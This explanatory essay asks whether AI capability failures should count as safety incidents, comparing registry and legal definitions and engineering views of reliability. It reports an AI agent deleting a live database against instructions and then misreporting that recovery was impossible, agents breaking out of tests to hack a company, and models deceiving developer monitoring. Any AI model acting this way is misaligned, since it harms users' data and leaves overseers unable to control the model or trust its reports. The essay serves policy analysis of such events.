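# Should AI capability shortfalls count as safety incidents or be recorded separately?

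## What the dispute is about

An AI incident registry collects reports of AI systems that failed or caused harm. Nonprofit groups and international organizations run public registries, and a few governments now require companies to report certain events to an official one. The AI Incident Database, among the best known, opened to the public in November 2020 as a collection of harms and near harms. Within two years it held more than 300 incidents, and its editors had a growing number of submissions they had not accepted. Many described a danger but no event in which it had come about. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second, looser category for these submissions, called issues. Without it, they wrote, the line between an incident and a rejected report was controversial.

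AI systems often make mistakes, such as getting a sum wrong or misreading a photograph, and usually nobody is harmed. Some people want these events in the same registry as safety incidents, while others would record them elsewhere or not at all. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions that laws and databases use and finds that they differ on whether harm must have happened. People also disagree about how to count events that did cause harm. The system may have been incompetent, or it may have been able to do the right thing and done something else, and it is not obvious that one total should cover both.

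### Terms

A capability shortfall occurs when a system fails because it cannot do the task, whether or not anyone is harmed. Misbehavior occurs when a system can do what its developer or user wants, and can tell that they want it, but does something else.

The blog essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* uses the example of a military drone that shoots a child to illustrate a closely related distinction. The drone might be unable to aim or to interpret what its camera picks up, in which case the essay calls it incapable. Or it might aim very well but have learned to shoot people in hats, because every soldier in its training data wore one and no civilian did. The essay calls this second drone misaligned, meaning that it is not trying to do what its developer or user wants. The distinction matters because better aim would fix the first drone but make the second deadlier.

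Misalignment is one cause of misbehavior, but a system can be misaligned without misbehaving. For example, if the drone with the hat rule cannot tell that its operators care about soldiers and are indifferent to hats, it is misaligned but does not meet the "could tell" part of the definition of misbehavior. One reader of the essay objected more broadly that, without a more exact definition of alignment, any departure from ideal behavior might count as an alignment problem, including that of ordinary buggy software. That seems a fair complaint about using "misaligned" as a label in a registry. Whether the system could have done the task and could tell what its user wanted is a narrower question, and investigators can at least look for evidence on it.

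Harm is a real adverse effect on people, property, institutions or the environment, beyond ordinary inconvenience. Near harm, also called a near miss, is an event that would readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot instead detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event is usually not near harm, because a built-in safeguard contained it. A hazard is a condition that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so.

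The definition of an incident depends on the registry. Some registries include only harm involving an AI system, while others also include near harm.

### Cause and outcome

Five cases cover most of the disputed ground:

- A model fails a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks.
- A chatbot gives a wrong answer and nobody relies on it.
- A lawyer files a brief with citations that a chatbot invented, as in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.
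- A coding agent deletes a live database despite instructions, as an agent from the software company Replit did in July 2025.
- A model deceives its developer's monitoring and no harm follows.

The table below classifies each of them by its most obvious reading, with causes as rows and outcomes as columns. The two near-harm entries are illustrations added to fill the middle column.

| | No harm | Near harm | Harm |
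|---|---|---|---|
| **Could not** | A model fails a benchmark. A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on. | A robot loses control of its arm, and a worker cuts the power. | A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented. |
| **Could, and did not** | A model deceives its developer's monitoring. | An agent starts to delete records against instructions, and an engineer cuts off its access in time. | A coding agent deletes a live database despite instructions. |

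The grid contains two independent questions. One, about the left-hand column, is whether poor performance without harm belongs in a registry at all. The AI Incident Database's editors normally exclude the failed benchmark and the unused wrong answer. But the deceived monitor is in the same column, and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires developers to report it when it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Anyone who would exclude all events without harm has to exclude this one too, or let the cause of a failure affect whether a registry admits it.

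The other question, about the right-hand column, is whether harmful events with different causes should count toward the same total. The invented citations and the deleted database both did damage, so nearly every registry would include both, but it could count them together or divide them by cause. Someone could favor either approach, whether they would admit every event or only harmful ones.

Outcomes are usually easier to establish than causes, but the Replit case shows that both can be uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's agent during a code freeze, when nothing on the running system is supposed to change. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Text it produced afterwards described running commands without authorization and "panicking" when database queries came back empty. The agent also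 told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he then restored it by hand.

*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) is an entry in the automated AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The entry, whose text is labeled "AI generated", attributes the event to a malfunction and refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered the data. "Malfunction" could describe either row of the grid, since the word fits an agent that lost track of its instructions and, loosely, one that had them in view and went ahead. The agent's own account of panicking is weak evidence either way, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what led to the action.

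A plainly technical fault can produce much the same outcome. SC Media UK's headline, *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, attributes the deletion to how the agent handled junctions, which are links that make one folder stand in for another. On that description, the event belongs in the top row. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study that searched public sources for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing their own objectives, addresses this kind of ambiguity. An agent that deletes files nobody asked it to delete may be pursuing an objective that conflicts with the user's, or it may have misunderstood or forgotten the request. The study instructed its classifier to assume ordinary error when in doubt. That choice is defensible, but it will probably put some real misbehavior in the top row.

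An investigator's view of the cause can also change while the facts of the event stay the same. *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that its models had affected outside parties during security tests. On July 30, 2026, the company described the events as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, partly because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. By September 9 it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward that belief, and it revised its explanation, though its account of which models did what had not changed. A registry that had filed the events by cause in August would have had to refile them within weeks.

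Two rows are also a simplification. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes three types of contributing factor: those in the system itself, such as its training data; those in its surroundings; and "cognitive" ones, such as misunderstanding a request. A prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the agent reads, is a surrounding factor that fits neither row well, because the agent was able to do its task but someone else's text diverted it. An investigator would want the longer list of factors, but the two rows are enough to show where people disagree about what to count.

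### Four answers

The main proposals for keeping the record are these:

- Record only harm and near harm, whatever the cause. All three cases in the left-hand column stay out.
- Record everything together, so that a single list runs from failed tests to deaths.
- Keep two registers, one for capability shortfalls and one for safety incidents, each with its own rule for what it admits.
- Keep one register with separate fields for cause and outcome, so that users can sort or filter the entries for themselves.

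Parts of the last two already exist. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a register of court cases involving one kind of failure, material that AI invented. He explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that an allegation is normally not enough for an entry, because the court must have found, or at least implied, that a party relied on the invented material. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, describe many databases for different purposes, run by many organizations that share their data. Unlike the grid, the slides divide the field into attacks on AI systems, deliberate misuse, and unintentional failures.

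An older set of annotations in the AI Incident Database has separate fields for whether an event caused harm or was a near miss, and whether it was accidental or deliberate. Of 100 annotated incidents, 41 are labelled "harm caused", 15 "near miss" and 44 "unclear". On intent, 72 are accidents, 4 are deliberate or expected, and 24 are unclear. Intent differs from the grid's distinction between "could not" and "did not", but the unclear cases are a rough indication of how often public reports leave such a field without a usable answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) goes further for AI agents by requiring entries to state, among other things, how much autonomy the agent had, how the trouble started and what the safeguards did.

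### What a registry is for

People keep these records for several reasons, and the best design for one may be poor for another.

Founders of AI registries most often justify them as a way to learn from failures, and they use aviation as their model. AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* partly credits the aviation industry's shared records for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Those records include small cockpit fires that the crew puts out at once, because a fault that hurts nobody can still be instructive. A registry built for learning therefore has reason to include a wide range of events and to collect detailed information about their causes.

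Accountability means holding someone responsible for harm already done. The grid's rows may matter less for this purpose, since a person whose data an agent destroyed has much the same complaint against the company whether the agent was confused or disobedient. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare. The two aims conflict because a company that volunteers its mistakes to a regulator will stop if the regulator fines it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments that want both may need several systems, each with one goal.

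Registries also supply statistics. The AI Incident Database describes itself as the world's standard measure of real-world AI harms, and journalists use its figures. Such a count is only as informative as the rule for what it includes. Charlotin's register had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026, as Robert reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Readers can consider that explanation because the register covers only one kind of failure. In a general total of AI incidents, a rise in other kinds could easily hide the same decline.

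The fourth purpose is legal duty. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a qualifying event to the state, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the event poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident therefore determines who has broken the law. Sidhu and colleagues point out that when jurisdictions define incidents differently, companies face conflicting obligations that someone eventually has to reconcile. They contrast this with schemes for sorting incidents after a registry has admitted them, which don't create the same problem because a single registry can use one scheme to classify why an event happened and another to classify what harm it did.

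## What current databases and laws count as an incident

No agreed definition of an AI incident exists. Wei and Heim wrote that none had emerged by July 2025, so they adopted what they call an effects-based working definition, under which an incident is an event that did real-world harm or could have done so but did not. Most definitions now in use are also effects-based. They differ mainly in how much harm they require and how close an event must have come to causing it. The reason the system failed has little bearing on whether an event counts, with one exception in California law.

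### The AI Incident Database

The second version of the database's guide, dated October 1, 2026, sets five questions for editors to ask about each submission. Atherton and McGregor expect a yes to all five before an editor creates an incident:

- Is there a specific event? A trend or a general criticism of a product is not enough.
- Is an AI system identifiable? The exact model can remain unknown.
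- Did the system help to cause the event? Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.
- Is there harm or credible near harm, to some identifiable party or interest, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

This test does not depend on why the system failed. The guide's optional "failure" label, offered alongside misuse and security, covers any system that does something harmful contrary to its intended task or to reasonable expectations. That includes both systems that could not do the task and systems that could have done it but did something else.

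A submission that describes a danger but no qualifying event usually becomes an issue. For example, a paper showing that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack is an issue. There is an incident only if someone uses the attack against a real target. Some submissions are neither. If thousands of people report that a chatbot is down, the database excludes the event unless the outage has a serious effect, such as interrupting emergency care.

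The guide also lists material that editors should presume is out of scope, including benchmark failures, model errors and hallucinations "that remain inside testing or private drafting" and have no consequential use. An editor can still accept a case if the source documents a concrete event that passes the harm and causation tests.

Legal work shows how the presumption operates. If a chatbot invents a citation and the lawyer catches it in a draft, the guide treats the error as a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the brief, the same error becomes an incident, dated to the day of filing, and the record can list the court and the parties as harmed. Correcting the filing later does not necessarily remove the incident. The guide's model title for such a record concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion containing "AI-Generated Legal Errors" that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed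 in *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. The chatbot's shortfall could be identical in both cases, and the classification depends on whether a person caught it before filing, so a fall in the number of these incidents might reflect more careful lawyers as well as better chatbots.

The near-harm rule, which requires that something outside the system prevented the harm, similarly depends on people. A bank employee who stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer clearly counts as outside the system. But the guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and organizational workflows, so an engineer whose job is to watch an agent and cut off its access might count as outside the system or part of it, depending on where the editor draws the boundary.

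The rule also fits poorly when an AI's own incompetence averted the harm. Suppose an agent tries to copy private files to an outside server and gets the command wrong. Nothing external intervened, so on a strict reading this is not near harm. The guide is looser about attacks on AI systems, where a failed step in the attack can be enough if a real target was in credible danger. An editor could reasonably extend that treatment to the agent, but the general rule does not require it.

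### The OECD and AIAAIC

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

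- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event "could plausibly lead" to one of the harms. Both categories have more severe grades, up to an AI disaster, which disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope.

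In this list, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. An event can qualify whether or not the system worked as its developer intended, because "use" and "malfunction" are alternatives.

Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. If a bystander stops a robot just before it hurts someone, the AI Incident Database therefore counts the event as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard. Anyone comparing their totals would have to adjust for this difference. The hazard category is also much broader than near misses, because it doesn't require that harm almost happened. A hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context as well as in the model itself. The OECD could therefore count some capability shortfalls that have hurt nobody as hazards, such as a known weakness in a system that a hospital is about to use.

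The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC) puts actual and potential harm in one category. Its definition, as reproduced by Sidhu and colleagues, covers sudden, publicly known events that amount to "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" and that have caused or might cause harm. This is wider than the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires actual harm. It is also narrower in some ways, because it excludes a slow accumulation of unfair decisions and events that a company keeps private.

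### The EU, California and New York

Lawmakers have mostly defined a narrower term that triggers a duty to report, rather than defining "incident" in general. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened. The wording is close to the OECD's definition of a "serious AI incident", although the OECD also requires the rights violation to be serious.

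A voluntary Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, covers more events than the Act. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, notes that near misses appear three times in the Code but not in the Act. For example, developers that have signed the Code must reassess their safety frameworks if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. They therefore have to consider more events than they have to report.

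California's term is "critical safety incident". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy, gives four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training);
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
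- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception does not count if it occurs within an evaluation the developer designed to elicit it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

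New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts California's term and definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version had tied safety incidents to death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. A California report contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. Neither form has a field for cause, so a state official who wanted to separate incompetence from misbehavior would have to work from the description.

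### Which duties apply in December 2026

The public databases impose no duties on anyone. California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a 72-hour reporting rule, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

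The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. One, under Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most powerful ones. They must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, "without undue delay". The obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. ComplexDiscovery reported this summer that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on August 2, 2026.

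Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 otherwise. It covers high-risk AI systems, and a package of amendments has postponed the main rules for these systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for many high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* places the postponed rules in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not formally cover it. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty will probably apply to few systems before December 2027.

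In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That result is unsurprising, because under the law a break-in at another company counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, involves loss of control that injures or kills someone, or involves the model deceiving its own developer in the way the fourth clause describes.

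State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted an earlier, broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis had called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

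In the EU, OpenAI filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis finds it hard to fit this event into the Act's definition because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, no published account identifies a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, and filling an abandoned wiki with chatter falls far short of serious harm to property. The Commission has not named the provision under which OpenAI filed. Hennis suggests that the Code of Practice made filing easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

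The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more than the minimum. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes its questions, which include how many incidents happened, where the EU was affected, and what the companies have changed in response. If companies report events that they may not have to report, the number of official filings will partly reflect their caution and concern for their reputations.

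### The five cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to the five cases from the previous section. For the laws, it shows only whether the event meets the definition, assuming that the law covers the developer and the model.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD | AIAAIC | EU "serious incident" | SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model fails a benchmark | No | Rarely a hazard | No | No | No |
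| A chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on | At most an issue | Sometimes a hazard | Probably not | No | No |
| A lawyer files citations that a chatbot invented | Incident | Probably an incident | Incident | Probably not | No |
| A coding agent deletes a live database despite instructions | Incident | Incident | Incident | Arguable | No |
| A model deceives its developer's monitoring, without harm | Issue, or possibly near harm | Probably a hazard | Arguable | No | Yes, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

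Most failed benchmark tests could not plausibly lead to any of the harms the OECD lists. A failure might still reveal a hazard if someone is about to use the model where that weakness could be dangerous, for example if it misreads chest scans and a clinic plans to rely on it. The hazard would then be the weakness combined with the planned use.

When nobody uses a wrong answer, its OECD classification depends on the subject. A wrong drug dose could plausibly lead to injury even if the user who received it ignored it, whereas a wrong film release date could not. AIAAIC's definition excludes both answers. It includes the phrase "potentially causes harm", but it also requires a public event that amounts to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and an unused answer is none of these.

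Invented citations injure nobody, but an opposing party may have to pay lawyers to look for cases that do not exist. The OECD counts financial harm as harm to property, so this is probably enough for an incident. It is unlikely to be "serious harm to property" under the EU's definition. The case under that definition would be stronger if the invented material led to someone losing their liberty or being denied a fair hearing, because the definition also covers infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

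Whether the deletion of a Replit customer's database counts as an incident under EU law depends on whether data is property and whether a reversible deletion is serious. The customer recovered the data, which makes it harder to argue that the deletion was serious. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, so data would probably count, but the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. Recovery matters less for inclusion in the AI Incident Database, because its editors can accept short-lived harm.

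If a model deceived its monitor but affected no one, the AI Incident Database would normally record an issue, provided the event became public. It could record near harm if the deception had let the model begin something destructive and an outsider had stopped it, though it is again unclear whether an engineer counts as an outsider. The OECD would probably treat the event as a hazard, because a developer that cannot see what a model is doing may fail to prevent harm. It is unclear whether the event qualifies as a disruption or a crisis under AIAAIC's definition. It might if the company disclosed it suddenly, but perhaps not if it appeared only in a paragraph of a technical report.

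In the first four columns, the cause of a failure matters only if it affects the harm that the failure did or might do. California's definition, and now New York's, differs because one clause singles out a kind of conduct.

### Deception without harm

Suppose one of a developer's models conceals from the company's monitoring software that it has used permissions it was supposed to leave alone. Another of its models, which reviews security logs, misses several suspicious entries because it loses track of long files. Nobody is harmed in either case. SB 53 might require the developer to report the concealment to the state within 15 days, but it does not require the developer to report the missed entries.

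The legislature's findings in SB 53 explain part of this. Reports are meant to help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Successfully fooling a monitoring system may well be a sign of an advanced capability, while losing track of a long file is not. The law also needs an earlier trigger because a regulator cannot wait for events that kill more than 50 people and then learn from the pattern.

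That second argument, however, supports reporting any strong warning sign, not deception in particular. A better reason to single out deception is that it undermines the monitoring a developer relies on to find other problems. Once a model has fooled the monitoring, a developer who sees a month with no detected problems cannot tell whether nothing happened or the model hid something. Missed log entries also leave gaps, but the weaker model is not trying to hide them, and an ordinary spot check has a fair chance of finding them.

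The objection is that this clause builds a theory of risk into a definition that should be neutral. It rests on the assumption that deception is an early sign of catastrophe and incompetence is not. If that is wrong, the state will not be able to tell from the reports, because it will have a file of deceptions and no comparable file of harmless errors. And it could be wrong, since a log reviewer too weak to notice an intrusion can leave a company as unaware of the danger as if a clever model had deceived it. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" adds to the problem because the developer is the first to judge whether an event meets that standard, and a developer that thinks its models are safe will probably find few events that do.

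Defenders of the clause can fairly reply that no definition is neutral. The AI Incident Database's near-harm rule rests on the assumption that a working built-in safeguard leaves little cause for concern, and the OECD's list of harms reflects a view about which interests deserve protection. Which harms matter is largely a question of values, so incident data can't settle it. But the clause relies on a prediction that deception precedes catastrophe more often than incompetence does, and the relevant data, if anyone collected it, could count against that prediction.

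On balance, the asymmetry seems reasonable as a rule for what a government must be told quickly, because a legal duty to report needs a narrow trigger and legislators often have to act on a prediction before they can test it. The asymmetry is a much weaker guide to what is worth recording.

It would also be easier to defend if the law provided a way to check the prediction. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not that of "critical safety incident". Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and outsiders will see only anonymized, aggregated information in annual reports that begin in January 2027. The state still has some room to decide how it uses the incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for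 International Peace, a US think tank, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law.

### Questions that remain open

In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues listed several unsettled questions about definitions: whether everyone should use one standard definition, where an incident ends and a near miss begins, and whether potential harm should count at all. Judging by the table, a single standard would be hard to agree on. Moving the OECD's near misses into its incident category would only relabel them, but adding near misses to the EU's "serious incident" category would create new legal duties for companies.

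They also ask how to validate a definition, which means checking its quality, its usefulness and whether it has the intended effect. There is no established method. One modest test would be to give the same reports to several trained editors and see how often they agree. Another would be to look for events that people clearly wanted to know about but the definition missed. The Hugging Face hack counts against SB 53 on the second test, because the law's author and the company responsible for the hack both wanted the law to cover more.

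Their remaining questions are when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how a registry should count harm from one model that is spread over many people or separate deployments. These questions matter especially for capability shortfalls, because a weakness in a widely used model can produce the same error for very many people.

The AI Incident Database can treat a repeat as a "variant" of a known incident if the system, the contributing causes and the harms are all similar. Court filings often fail this test because the lawyers do not disclose which chatbot they used, so an editor cannot establish that the system was the same. In those cases, the guide recommends only a looser link between the records. The OECD's definition covers a "series of events", and Perset and Aranda note that an accumulation of smaller incidents could lead to a serious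 one, though they do not specify how many it would take.

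## Why safety engineers separate reliability from safety

Safety engineers distinguished reliability from safety long before anyone kept lists of AI incidents. Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function, while safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, judged for the whole system in use. A capability shortfall lowers reliability, but it may or may not make anyone less safe, and that affects whether it belongs in a safety record.

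### Leveson's argument

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a pioneer of system safety, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Her claim replaces a belief she considers one of the most pervasive in engineering, that accidents will not happen if components do not fail.

The claim follows fairly directly from her definitions. A component fails when it does not perform its intended function as specified in its requirements. Reliability is the probability that something meets its requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. The requirements may not rule out every such loss. For example, if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody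 designed them to stop a car in that distance.

The 1999 crash of NASA's Mars Polar Lander illustrates why reliable parts are not enough to make a system safe. When the landing legs deployed during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal. But the software engineers had taken such signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed, so their program shut down the descent engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. The mistake lay in how the designers had combined the parts, so making each part more reliable would not have prevented it.

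Reliability is not necessary for safety either, because engineers can design a system to fail into a safe state. A factory press might stop whenever a hand or a speck of dust blocks its light sensor. It could halt production several times a day without hurting anyone. Leveson also gives the example of operators who prevent an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure that would be dangerous in the circumstances. They are unreliable in the sense that they do not do what the procedure requires.

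Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank ruptures less often, but it may do more damage when it ruptures, because the pressure inside is higher by then.

The distinction between reliability and safety holds for complete systems as well as components, even though the lander as a whole was arguably unreliable, since its function was to land. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxins into the surrounding area. She separates requirements, which come from the plant's mission, from constraints on how it may carry out that mission. The separation is partly a choice of words, since the owner could write "release no toxins" into the requirements and then count every release as a failure. But the resulting failure rate would combine toxic releases with late deliveries, and anyone interested in safety would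 have to separate them again.

The same problem can arise with people. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees can pursue an organization's other goals very reliably while compromising safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down to a construction milestone for the International Space Station. An AI agent that always finishes its task but deletes whatever is in the way would also be reliable in this sense.

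### Two detectors

Suppose a warehouse is choosing between two detectors that spot people in the path of its driverless vehicles. Detector A fails in 2% of cases, but in 99% of those failures it detects the fault and triggers a stop. Detector B fails in 0.2% of cases but gives no warning when it fails.

The share of cases that end in a hazard is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that don't trigger a stop. This is 0.02% for A (2% × 1%) and 0.2% for B (0.2% × 100%).

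| Per 100,000 cases | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2,000 | 200 |
| Failures that trigger a stop | 1,980 | 0 |
| Failures that leave a hazard | 20 | 200 |

B fails a tenth as often as A but is ten times as hazardous. Its manufacturer could make it as safe as A by cutting its failure rate by 90%, or by having it signal 90% of its failures without changing that rate.

A registry of all failures would make A look like the worse product. A registry of harms would eventually rank the two correctly, but only after B had injured enough people to reveal the difference. The AI Incident Database would normally leave out A's 1,980 stops because a built-in safeguard contained each failure. That seems right for a list of incidents, but an engineer choosing between the detectors would want to know about those stops.

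The ranking also depends on where the vehicles operate. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, but it can be dangerous in the fast lane of a highway. If more than about 9% of A's stops were themselves hazardous, A would be worse than B. Human supervision can also change the ranking. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) points out that a workflow shared by a human and an AI fails only when both miss the same hazard. If a supervisor caught 95% of B's silent failures, 10 hazards would remain per 100,000 cases, fewer than A leaves without a supervisor. That catch rate may be optimistic, because someone who has watched B get 499 cases out of 500 right will probably stop looking closely.

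*When and How Severely* (2026) reports a similar pattern in driving models whose cameras or other sensors receive noisy data. Two kinds of disturbance can produce the same average error in a vehicle's path but carry different risks, because one leads mostly to mild errors and the other to severe ones.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the reliability of AI agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, where safety means only that failures have limited consequences. Unlike Leveson's usage, this makes safety a part of reliability. But the paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, because an average can hide the catastrophic failures of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

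Rabanser and colleagues' separate safety score has a version of the same weakness. They multiply the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations, then subtract the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a severe one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. Readers need to see frequency and severity separately to tell the two agents apart, and Rabanser and colleagues report both.

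### Hazards when nothing has broken

Safety engineering also offers support for including capability shortfalls in a safety record. ISO 26262, a long-standing car industry standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It rests on the assumption that a vehicle is safe if it does what its designers intended. That assumption is doubtful for a vehicle that relies on cameras and software to perceive the road, because it can fail to recognize a pedestrian even when every part is working.

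ISO (2022), the international standards body, published a second standard, ISO 21448, to cover this gap. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", which means the absence of unreasonable risk from what ISO calls functional insufficiencies. These are of two kinds:

- An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the designers asked for, such as leaving uncommon road signs out of the specification. The Mars Polar Lander's software had a problem of this sort.
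- A performance insufficiency is a limit on technical capability, such as a sensor's range or a classifier's accuracy. This is close to a capability shortfall.

ISO singles out machine learning as an area where such problems are relevant. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Nothing has broken, but the car behind may hit the braking car.

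The line between a fault and a limit is not always clear. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts sensor problems between the two standards by root cause. A firmware crash falls under ISO 26262, and interference from airborne particles falls under ISO 21448. But a sensor that has drifted out of calibration with age could fall under either.

ISO 21448 therefore supports treating some capability shortfalls as safety matters, but not all of them. The standard counts a technical limit as a performance insufficiency only if, when triggered by some condition on the road, it contributes to hazardous behavior or to a failure to prevent or detect foreseeable misuse. Until engineers have established that connection, they can call the limit a "potential" performance insufficiency.

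A limit in one part of a vehicle causes injury only after several steps. A condition triggers the limit, and that part produces a wrong output. The output, perhaps combined with errors elsewhere, makes the vehicle behave dangerously. Someone is then harmed only if the surroundings allow it and nobody regains control in time. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies this to a detector that uses lidar, a laser-based sensor. Its results describe only the detector, because a wrong detection must pass through the software that tracks objects, combines sensor data and plans the vehicle's path before it can cause a dangerous maneuver.

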